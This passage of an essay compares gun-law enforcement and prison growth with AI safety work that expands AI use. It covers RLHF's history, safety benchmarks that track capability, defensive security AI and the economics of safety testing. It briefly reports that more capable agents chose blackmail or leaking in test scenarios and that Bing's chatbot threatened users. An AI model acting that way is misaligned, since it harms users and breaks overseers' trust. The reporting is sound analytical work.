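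Shootings also rose as possession arrests increased. This is weak evidence that the arrests failed, because The Marshall Project found that police often make more of them after violence increases. A state advisory council reported in 2022 that longer sentences for gun crimes had "no measurable impact" on how often people committed those crimes, according to The Chicago Reporter. That is a good reason to doubt that longer sentences reduce gun crime, but it does not show what would happen if carrying a gun without a licence were legal.

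*Punishing Fear*, a report by Chicago Appleseed, which campaigns for court reform, blames increasingly strict licensing laws for drawing more people into the courts. The people who had only one of the two licences fit this explanation. But Illinois banned almost everyone from carrying a loaded gun in public until 2013, so the carry licence made the law more permissive. Arrests for illegal possession in Houston also rose by more than 70% between 2019 and 2021, while Texas was loosening its gun laws. Police priorities seem to matter at least as much as how strict the law is.

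### How many people are in prison for gun offences

Jouet writes that most prisoners are not in prison for gun crime, and that the exact share is hard to determine. Official tables separate weapons offences from crimes such as robbery and murder, which may also involve a gun. One can still roughly estimate how many people are in prison mainly for illegally having, carrying or selling a gun.

If everyone convicted under section 922(g) served the average sentence in full, federal prisons would hold this many of them at a time:

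7,245 people a year × 6 years ≈ 43,000

The real number is lower, because prisoners can earn up to about 15% off their sentences for good behaviour, and judges sentenced a fifth of these people mainly for something else, such as drug trafficking. Allowing for both leaves about 30,000 people. In state prisons, a weapons offence is the most serious crime of roughly one prisoner in 20, or about 50,000 people. The two groups together make up about 80,000 of the country's 1.2 million sentenced prisoners, or 7%.

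These prisoners can account for only a small part of the prison boom. The imprisonment rate in 2023 was 360 per 100,000 residents, about 250 above its old average of 110. Seven percent of the 2023 rate is about 25 per 100,000, so even if nobody had been in prison for a weapons offence before the boom, gun offenders would make up only about a tenth of the increase.

This leaves out the extra years that gun laws add to sentences for other crimes. In a 2016 federal survey, about a fifth of prisoners said they had a gun with them during their offence. Without those laws, most of them would probably still have gone to prison, but some would have left sooner.

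Possession laws could also reduce imprisonment by preventing shootings. The median time served for murder in state prisons is 17.5 years, about three times the average federal sentence for illegal possession. The laws would therefore prevent as much prison time as they impose if they prevented one murder conviction for every three people imprisoned for possession. That would be difficult in Chicago, where police make no arrest in more than eight out of ten shootings. Preventing a shooting that would have gone unsolved still protects the victim, but it doesn't reduce imprisonment.

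### Who asked for prison

Others besides gun-control supporters helped build this system. Charles describes support for harsh gun sentences in both parties and cites Forman's finding that both Black and white lawmakers backed mandatory terms. Support among Democrats has weakened, but in a 2022 poll that Jouet cites, 50% of them still wanted stricter sentences for violent crime, compared with 81% of Republicans.

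The law professor Benjamin Levin argues that gun possession laws share many of the faults of the war on drugs. They punish people for a risk of future harm, and the burden falls heavily on Black communities. He also notes, as Jouet reports, that opponents of gun control have often made an exception for criminal penalties, because these let them talk about dangerous people instead of guns.

Supporters of gun control in Massachusetts first sought a complete handgun ban, but the gun lobby defeated both bills that proposed one. In 1974 the state adopted a compromise, a minimum sentence of one year in jail for having an unlicensed gun outside one's home or business. The Marshall Project's *Politicians Still Say Longer Prison Sentences Prevent Gun Violence* (2015) describes this law as the first of its kind in the country.

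In the 1980s, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the most powerful American gun-rights group, began promoting tougher sentences as an alternative to gun restrictions, according to The Trace (2016), a news site that covers gun violence. The NRA backed a 1986 federal law that lengthened sentences for gun crimes and loosened limits on the supply of guns.

The NRA also supported Project Exile, which began in Richmond, Virginia, in 1997. Prosecutors there took felons caught with guns to federal court, where they faced at least five years in prison. The NRA gave the programme $100,000. *Targeting Criminals, Not Gun Owners* (2006), published by its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, summed up the strategy as "Get tough on criminals, not on our right to own guns". The article credits Exile with a 62% fall in Richmond's murder rate, but crime was falling across the country at the time.

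In 2000 the House of Representatives voted 358 to 60 to take the idea nationwide, and NRA-ILA (2000) announced the result with approval. The bill, *Project Exile* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000), offered states grants to adopt mandatory minimum sentences for gun offences.

Gun-rights groups have not supported every such law. In 2013 Chicago's Democratic mayor, Rahm Emanuel, wanted longer minimum sentences for illegal possession, and the NRA joined Black politicians and activists to defeat the plan. The NRA then supported a version aimed at repeat offenders and gang members, according to NRA-ILA's *Illinois* (2013).

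Gun Owners of America, which is further to the right, has opposed longer sentences for gun offences for decades, according to AmmoLand's *The Real Dangers of So Called 'Tough On Crime Bills'* (2020). But The Trace reports that the group lobbied hard against a Senate bill that would have reduced some federal gun sentences.

This weakens the charge against gun-control supporters but doesn't clear them. They helped win the broad 1968 ban on possession, and some, like Emanuel, wanted harsher penalties for breaking gun laws. Their main opponents, who preferred prison to limits on guns, share responsibility for the long sentences. Congress was also lengthening drug sentences in the 1980s, so it might well have done the same for gun crimes without a gun-control movement.

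### The case for banning possession

One can object to long prison sentences and still want to keep some people from having guns. *In Defense of Felon-in-Possession Laws* (2022), by the law professor Dru Stevenson, defends the federal ban. A basic argument for such a ban is that police should not have to wait until a dangerous person fires a gun. People who have committed violent crimes are more likely than others to commit one in the future.

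A ban limited to violent felons would also miss some dangerous people. Someone who committed a violent act may have pleaded guilty to a lesser, nonviolent crime, and official records would then show only that crime. The broader ban also gives gun dealers a legal reason to refuse a sale when a background check turns up a felony.

But these arguments do not justify a ban as broad as the current one. Only 18% of people sentenced for felonies in state courts in 2006 had committed a violent felony. The arguments also do not justify such long prison terms. The Justice Department says that harsher punishment does little to deter crime, and that a high chance of getting caught deters it much more. A government could keep the ban, apply it to fewer people and imprison those who violate it for months instead of years.

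### Permits and rules for dealers

Governments can also enforce the ban when someone tries to buy a gun. In a permit-to-purchase system, the buyer applies for a permit and officials check their record before the sale. Someone with a disqualifying conviction is more likely to be refused a permit than sent to prison.

Connecticut began requiring permits for handgun purchases in 1995, and Missouri repealed a similar law in 2007. Researchers including Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University estimated that Connecticut then had fewer gun homicides than it would have had without the change, and Missouri had more. Two states are not much evidence, but these results are encouraging because they are what one would expect if permits save lives. However, requiring permits does not guarantee fewer prisoners. In Illinois, people can be imprisoned for owning a gun without the required licence.

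Rules for dealers put the burden on businesses, and officials can enforce them by inspecting a shop or taking away its licence, without sending anyone to prison. Many of the guns that Chicago police recover were first sold legally by nearby suburban shops. Webster told The Marshall Project that possession cases should not overshadow gun trafficking and illegal sales, and Charles recommends lawsuits against irresponsible sellers.

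These measures work slowly because Americans already own about 300 million guns. A city cannot reduce the number of guns on its streets within a few months by regulating new sales, which helps explain why police keep relying on possession arrests.

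## Safety work that makes AI more useful

Gun laws increase the prison population because governments enforce them with prison sentences. Similarly, some AI safety work increases AI use because people carry it out with AI models. Other safety work makes a model better at its job, which can attract customers who did not want the old version. The most important example is the training method behind ChatGPT, which began as research on how to make AI systems do what people want.

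### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt so that the model can learn which ones went well. A video game supplies a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how well a table has been cleaned, and a rough formula may reward the wrong behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this problem to the fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. They proposed learning the score from people's preferences.

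Contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program learned to score clips so that the scores predicted people's choices:

chance that people prefer clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. When the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%, and it rises to 73% when A leads by one point. The robot then practised using the learned scores, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. It learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

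The researchers also wrote that being able to train AI on goals that are hard to write down "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. Until then, the language model had learned only to continue text, so a user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old (Fortune, 2022).

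In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model would score highly.

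Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had, spending more on alignment (making a model do what people intend) was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

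OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data (OpenAI, 2022). Two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Did it speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI until early 2021, defended the research in 2023 against people in AI safety who thought it had done more harm than good. He made what he called a wild guess that his work there had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to their revenue. He believed ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

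One critic replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of this effect to training with human feedback, arguing that earlier chatbots had failed because companies could not stop them from saying embarrassing things, and that the new method gave much finer control. The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023 and may not have been trained this way. But others blamed poor training data, and Microsoft had not explained how it trained the chatbot.

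The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was happy to accept an effect of that size. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

These guesses can be turned into a rough effect on use. Suppose that AI use doubles every year and that ChatGPT moved the whole curve earlier by some number of weeks:

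use with ChatGPT ÷ use without it = 2^(weeks ÷ 52)

One week raises use by about 1% at any given time, and 16 weeks raises it by about 24%. Human feedback accounts for only part of either increase, because ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and a simple, free website.

The lower end seems more likely. InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3, for so little money, that a company selling language models would probably have found something similar before long. But if companies would soon have trained their models this way anyway, the research did little harm and also added little safety. Christiano answers that an early start let researchers move on to harder problems sooner.

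Jan Leike, who worked on both papers, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he did not expect human feedback to keep working as models improve, because it relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. The method could therefore keep helping companies sell AI after it has stopped making AI safe.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Human feedback is one technique, and other safety research might do less for sales. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether simply being more capable gives a model a better score on safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

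They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and general knowledge. The score was the weighted average of the test results that best captured the differences between the models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in those results. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means they are reversed.

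| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers people like | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoids stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Resists tricks written by people to get forbidden answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
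| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −86% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

This is weaker evidence for the expansion argument than it looks, because it shows that more capable models score better on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. The InstructGPT results are better evidence for the argument because they compare models with the same design before and after the training.

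Later work supports part of the 2024 result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds that capability tests largely agree with one another, with a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new model.

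But Desai and colleagues also found that tests of the same safety concept often agree only weakly. If "safety" covers several properties, there is no single answer to whether it rises with capability.

The evidence is less reassuring for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in invented scenarios (knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with safety score). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a 2026 review, likewise cites early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack.

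These studies are small, and small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two safety tests in seven models, but it disappeared when they looked at 18. Still, another review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses by much more than general improvement would predict.

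Safety work probably increases AI use most when it makes a model truthful, reliable and good at following instructions, because customers already want those things. Removing a model's knowledge of cyberattacks or making it refuse dangerous requests offers most buyers less direct benefit, although it may help a developer get a powerful model released.

### Better models and new prison cells

Prison officials who lost overcrowding lawsuits preferred the remedy that also gave them more money and space. Developers have a similar reason to prefer safety work that improves the product. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when its developer makes it safer, and warn that companies may not adopt a technique with a high tax. If they are right, the safety measures that spread most easily will be the ones that also help sales, just as legislators found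 building prisons easier to accept than releasing prisoners.

The additions also remain after the safety measures end. Florida kept its new cells after the court case ended, and a developer that abandoned its safety framework would still have a model that follows instructions well.

However, improvement leads to growth more directly for AI than it did for prisons, because a better model attracts users by itself, while police, prosecutors and judges have to fill a new cell. The best national study found that prison construction after a court order led to very few extra prisoners. The difference remains even if human feedback would have arrived without safety researchers.

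### Finding software flaws before attackers do

Safety work can also increase AI use without improving the model, when the work involves running one. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the flaws one of the most serious security issues in recent memory and said that AI had found them before attackers did. OpenAI sells the model, so it had an interest in describing the discovery this way.

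In the PHP Foundation's account, AI played a somewhat different role. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws dated back to a 2024 security audit. The developers had argued for months about how to fix it without breaking other software. The few people who knew the code well enough were busy, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. An outside review by AI companies in August 2026 finally drew serious attention to both flaws. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI had turned a two-year-old bug into working attacks within two weeks.

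AI seems to have mattered less for finding that flaw than for proving it was dangerous, which got it fixed. The case also shows why defensive use of AI tends to grow. Once a model can turn an old bug into an attack in two weeks, it is no longer safe to leave alone a bug that had been harmless for two years, and somebody has to run a model over the old code before an attacker does. The next, stronger model may find flaws that this one missed, so the work has to be repeated.

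Developers already serve this demand, OpenAI with GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic with its verification programmes for security teams.

There seems to be no published figure for how much of all AI use is defensive, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that 300,000 organizations come to need advanced cyber tools, in line with Anthropic's forecast, and each uses as much AI as 30 ordinary people. Compared with the 100 million people who were using ChatGPT in January 2023, they would account for this share of the total:

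(300,000 × 30) ÷ (100,000,000 + 300,000 × 30) ≈ 8%

The share would be lower today because AI now has many more ordinary users. It would be higher if each organization used as much AI as several hundred people do, which is possible for a company that scans all its code every week.

Monitoring could add more. If all AI work carried the 20% overhead of the monitoring OpenAI added after the Hugging Face breach, monitoring would make up a sixth of the total (20 ÷ 120), but most AI work is probably not monitored so closely. Security work and monitoring together make up perhaps 1% to 10% of AI use, though 10% could easily be too low if agents do most of the work in future.

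That is similar to the 7% of American prisoners held mainly for weapons offences. In both cases, the enforcement adds to the whole but is a small part of it.

Unlike gun enforcement, which adds prisoners but not guns, defensive AI increases the use of the same technology that made the defence necessary. In that respect, it is closer to arming more police officers because more criminals have guns. Someone who worries only about cyberattacks can count defensive AI as enforcement, but someone who worries about society's growing dependence on frontier models has to count it as growth in the target. Defensive AI is also much less harmful to the people it affects, since a software audit mostly creates work for the people who maintain the code, while a prison sentence harms the person who serves it.

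### When growth is not a failure

An engineer who makes cars safer does not usually regret it if more people drive. Similarly, a researcher who wants AI to be truthful and follow instructions may see its wider use as a success. Christiano and colleagues hoped for wider use from the beginning. If they wanted a better product, they succeeded, as did the women's groups that wanted more rapists in prison.

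This is a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that total harm went down. That depends on two numbers:

total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

In tasks where the answer should have come only from a text the user supplied, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. That improvement would reduce the total number of such errors only if use less than about doubled. Use grew by far more than that after ChatGPT, so the total has very likely risen, unless later models cut the error rate as fast as use grew.

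That may be acceptable. People kept using ChatGPT despite its errors, presumably because the good answers helped them more than the bad ones hurt them. This argument is much weaker when someone else bears the harm. The owner of a hacked website had no say in which model the attacker used, whereas a user who gets a wrong answer can try another product. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse. When they told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

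## How approval changes the number of buyers

Some safety work attracts users by making a model better, but a safety test can attract them just by persuading people that the model is less dangerous than they feared. Economists have studied this effect for more than 50 years in markets for cars, food and medical devices. Their work suggests that the same test can raise or lower sales, depending largely on whether people were already buying.

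### Used cars

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad cars, showed that a market can vanish when sellers know more than buyers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, ranks the article among the most important on the economics of information.

Akerlof imagined used cars whose quality ranged evenly from 0 to 2. Owners valued each car at its quality and buyers valued it at one and a half times as much, so every car should have found a buyer. But buyers couldn't tell the cars apart, so all of them had to sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only people whose cars were worth 1 or less to them would sell. The average car on offer would then have a quality of 0.5, which buyers would value at 0.75, so they would refuse to pay 1. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the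 best remaining cars then drop out:

average value to buyers = 1.5 × (price ÷ 2) = 0.75 × price

The cars on offer are always worth less than their price, so nobody buys one. If both sides knew the quality of each car, all the cars would sell, as long as buyers had enough money. The cars would also sell if both sides were equally ignorant, so the difference in knowledge prevents the sales.

Akerlof listed several institutions that help in such markets, including guarantees, brand names, and licences for doctors and other professionals. In his model, a reliable way to recognize good cars would take the market from no sales to many.

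In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn of a similar problem in AI, where careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less on safety. They want independent experts to check those claims using the companies' confidential information.

The AI market has not collapsed, and Akerlof's list helps explain why. The leading developers have brand names, so a disappointed customer can punish them by leaving. People can also try a chatbot for free, but this only shows them whether it writes good emails, not whether it will leak a customer's data once in 100,000 uses. The lemons problem in AI is therefore probably limited to rare or hidden faults, which safety tests are meant to find.

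### One test in two markets

A test can change sales even if no seller is hiding anything. Suppose that 100 AI systems are on offer, of which 60 are safe. A buyer gains 100 from a safe system and loses 100 from an unsafe one, but can't tell which is which. An untested system is worth this much on average:

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = 20

Now suppose that a test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. It passes 57 safe systems and 8 unsafe ones, 65 in all. A system that has passed is worth much more:

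(57 × 100 − 8 × 100) ÷ 65 ≈ 75

What happens next depends on the price, which here includes everything the buyer has to spend, such as the cost of training staff.

| Price | Sold without the test | Sold with the test | Unsafe systems sold without the test | Unsafe systems sold with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 65 | 40 | 8 |

At a price of 30, nobody would buy an untested system, so all sales depend on the test, including those that put 8 unsafe systems into use. At a price of 10, everyone would buy even without the test, so introducing it cuts sales by 35 and keeps 32 of the 40 unsafe systems out of use.

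The test works here even if the government bans nothing. Of the 35 systems that fail, 32 are unsafe, so no buyer who knew the result would want one. This is true only if an unsafe system harms the person who buys it, because a criminal looking for help with a break-in might prefer a system that had failed.

Real markets contain both kinds of buyer. Suppose that some buyers face the price of 30 and hesitate, while the rest face the price of 10 and already buy. For every 100 systems they might buy between them, the test has this effect:

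change in sales = (65 × hesitant share) − (35 × share already buying)

| Hesitant share | Change in sales | Change in unsafe systems sold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −15 | −24 |
| 50% | +15 | −12 |
| 90% | +55 | +4 |

Sales grow if more than 35% of the market is hesitant, but the number of unsafe systems grows only if more than 80% is. Between those points, the test increases sales but still reduces the number of unsafe systems, so growth in sales alone doesn't show that a test has backfired.

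Even with a hesitant share above 80%, the growth may be worthwhile. At a price of 30, the 65 systems produce a total benefit of 4,900 for buyers and sellers, ignoring the cost of making them. The 8 unsafe systems would outweigh this benefit only if each did more than about 610 of damage to other people. A system that makes billing errors is unlikely to do that much damage, but one that helps somebody make a biological weapon could do far more.

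A useless test does more harm. Suppose it passes 95% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones. A system that passes is still worth only 20, but buyers who mistake the test for the good one think the system is worth 75. At a price of 30, they buy all 95 systems that pass, including 38 unsafe ones, whereas they would have bought none without the test.

The example also understates one danger of AI, because a faulty used car affects one buyer, while every copy of a frontier model has the same faults. If one model passes the good test and everyone adopts it, there is a 12% chance (8 in 65) that everyone is using an unsafe model.

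### Drugs, food and heart stents

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who studies drug regulation, argues that approval usually expands markets. In *Approval Regulation*, a 2009 talk on whether the approach could work for consumer finance, he said that regulation does more than intervene in existing markets and "also makes a market". He predicted that it would mainly increase demand rather than restrict supply.

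The prediction comes from a mathematical model in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, by Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009). In the model, a company can sell a product only if a regulator approves it, and the regulator has higher standards than the company. The company therefore runs more experiments than it would have run on its own, and buyers are less uncertain about the products on sale. Because people lose something when they give up a product they have started using, they switch more readily to one they know more about. According to the model, they buy more "even if approval regulation produces little or no improvement in safety or quality".

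This resembles the criticism of AI testing, but the model leaves out sudden disasters (such as a toaster exploding), which are the main concern with frontier AI. It also assumes that buyers trust the regulator and can easily learn the results.

Carpenter suggested checking whether people buy more or less of a product after regulation begins. A historical study of American food by the economist Marc Law found that state regulation was associated with higher consumption. However, the states did not require approval before sale, so the study supports the general idea that regulation can increase consumption more than it supports the model itself. In 2009, Carpenter thought the evidence on drugs was partly positive but too early to be conclusive.

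Better evidence comes from stents, small mesh tubes doctors use to treat narrowed heart arteries. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied their use from 2004 to 2013 at 416 hospitals in five European countries and 372 in the United States. European rules required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted proof that it was effective, usually from a large randomized trial. The median stent had been tested on 1,313 patients before it went on sale in the US, compared with 280 in Europe.

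Many stents were already on sale in Europe while their US trials were still running, so European doctors could use both stents with new evidence arriving and stents without it. As the evidence came in, doctors used the stents being tested more, and their use became steadier. Use of the other stents showed neither change. AI lacks this kind of comparison between similar products when only some have new test results.

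Grennan and Town then built a model that estimates how many patients would get a stent under different amounts of testing. It also estimates how far the average stent's benefit to the patient, in dollars, would fall short of what doctors expected. Multiplying the two estimates gives the total shortfall.

| Testing before sale | Patients given a stent | Average shortfall per stent | Total shortfall per 100 patients |
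|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 | $13,700 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 | $13,400 |
| European requirements plus 30 months of US-style trials | 30.3% | $221 | $6,700 |

European testing nearly doubles the use of stents but leaves the total shortfall about the same, because the stents fall short only half as often or half as badly. Another 30 months of trials increases use by much less but halves the total shortfall. Carpenter and colleagues' model also implies that the first information about a product affects demand the most. If AI works the same way, a developer's first set of credible tests would bring in many more customers than its tenth.

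The row without testing is the least reliable, because every stent sold in Europe had passed some tests. The estimates also leave out any effect of testing on prices or the number of products. In practice, strict rules keep products off the market, and American doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from, compared with 39 in Europe. Heart specialists are also unusually well-informed buyers who follow trial results at conferences, and few AI buyers could interpret a safety evaluation as well.

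### Consumers

More than a billion people already use AI, often for free, so consumers mostly resemble the buyers at the price of 10. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 66% said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, and a reassuring test would not turn them into new users.

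Experiments suggest that safety labels can still affect what consumers say they would use. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Participants said they trusted products with better labels more and were more likely to use them, and they thought these products were worth more money.

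People rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium one. An earlier experiment by Pfeuffer on data security labels found the same pattern. If real buyers behave like this, accurate labels would attract customers to the best products and drive them away from the worst. Total use would grow only if more products scored above the middle than below it, or if good labels had a stronger effect than bad ones.

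*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a simpler label, which a product either has or lacks. The label increased trust and intention to use, and it worked better when it listed the principles behind it. The first experiment had 128 participants, a number chosen to detect a medium-sized effect. They were recruited through social media and direct messages, their average age was 28, and two thirds lived in Germany, so they don't represent the public.

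De Almeida and colleagues also found that after seeing a labelled product, people were less willing to use an unlabelled one. Some of the labelled product's gain would therefore come from its competitors and would not increase the total use of AI.

Economic theory predicts that this could go much further. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. If sellers can prove their quality, the best ones do so. Buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst say nothing. Pfeuffer's participants instead gave unlabelled products the benefit of the doubt. They may have assumed that nobody had assessed those products yet, which is true of most AI products today.

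Not every study finds an effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels made no difference. The paper also describes a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the product enough. In a survey the paper cites, about 71% of investors who had used a robo-adviser said certification was very important when they looked for a financial adviser, but people who say this may still choose on price.

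*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments, in which some of the 2,610 participants saw a warning that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The warnings lowered people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. In a random pair of one warned and one unwarned person, the warned person would be the keener to return about 46% or 47% of the time, compared with 50% if the warnings had no effect. The warnings also had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

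These experiments measure what people say about a product they have just met, and people risk nothing by saying they would use an invented fridge. The experiments also show that people respond to a label without knowing whether the test behind it is any good, as in the example of the useless test. But most consumers never see a frontier safety evaluation, and those who do usually use chatbots already. Published evaluations have probably had very little effect on the number of people who use chatbots.

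### Hospitals, banks and governments

Large organizations are more likely to be the buyers at the price of 30. A hospital has to connect a model to its records, train its staff and check for errors that could kill a patient. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels had stronger effects on trust and willingness to use AI when the stakes were high. De Almeida and colleagues found effects at both high and low stakes. Both papers studied individuals, though, and a hospital decides through committees and lawyers.

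Brundage and colleagues write that credible audits "unlock" wider adoption by organizations that now hesitate. Each organization could rely on a shared audit instead of paying for its own investigation, which would matter most to organizations without AI experts. An audit may also reduce an organization's legal risk and help it get insurance, since some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI.

This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many organizations are waiting for an audit. Some of its proponents work for organizations that test AI or insure against its failures, such as Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they would gain from more auditing.

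Their best historical example is aviation. Leaders of the young American industry campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed "the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action". Many more people fly now, but flying has also become much safer, so few people would call that growth a failure of aviation safety.

Governments hope for the same effect in AI. The EU's AI Act is meant both to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and to protect health, safety and rights (Article 1). Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) recommends supporting businesses that test and certify AI in order to increase trust and adoption. America's AI Action Plan (2025), the Trump administration's strategy, attributes slow adoption in fields such as healthcare partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing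 risk. These governments want testing and standards partly because they bring in new customers, whereas prison reformers mostly did not want more prisoners.

However, these buyers may learn little from the tests that frontier developers run today. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patients' records needs to know how often it will leave out an allergy. A test of whether the model can help make a biological weapon doesn't measure that. The hospital would learn almost nothing from a pass, and if it were careless, it might treat the pass as general approval. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would be more relevant because they would also cover the security of customers' data and errors such as false medical information.

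Buyers' response also depends on who issues the approval. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, many interviewees wanted a central body to produce the labels. This fits Carpenter's condition that buyers must trust the regulator. A developer's report on its own model should therefore attract fewer cautious buyers than a government's approval would, so a licensing system could expand use more than today's voluntary tests do.

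Testing probably increases the use of frontier AI by organizations and has little effect on consumers. The hesitant share of users is very likely below 35%, the point at which the example's test starts to increase sales. The hesitant share of spending or computing power could be higher, because one bank can use as much AI as thousands of people. Testing also removes fewer products than in the example, because developers usually add safeguards to models that fail and release them later, so the real break-even point is lower than 35%.

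### Scandals

Unsafe products can destroy the demand for safe ones. Brundage and colleagues point to the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, after which people distrusted other companies' products as well, and to the Three Mile Island accident, which set back the American nuclear industry. The comparison so far has left out this effect by assuming that a market without testing would carry on as before.

Suppose that in the market with a price of 10, each unsafe system has a 2% chance of causing a scandal so bad that people stop buying AI altogether. Without the test, 40 unsafe systems are in use, and the market has a 45% chance of surviving (0.98^40). With the test there are only 8, and the chance is 85% (0.98^8). The expected number of systems still in use is then:

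without the test: 100 × 0.45 ≈ 45

with the test: 65 × 0.85 ≈ 55

A test that cuts sales by a third at first can therefore leave more systems in use later. The 2% figure is invented, and some scandals would do less damage than the example assumes. ChatGPT's users have put up with many errors, and AI companies kept growing after the breach at Hugging Face. But an accident that killed people could do more damage, especially to sales to hospitals and governments, which have to answer to the public.

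A scandal involving an approved model could do more lasting damage, because buyers would start to doubt the approval as well as the model. Carpenter and colleagues noted in 2009 that the FDA seemed to have lost public confidence in recent years. A regulator that nobody trusts can still block dangerous products, but its approval no longer attracts many buyers.

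## What certification and licensing laws reward

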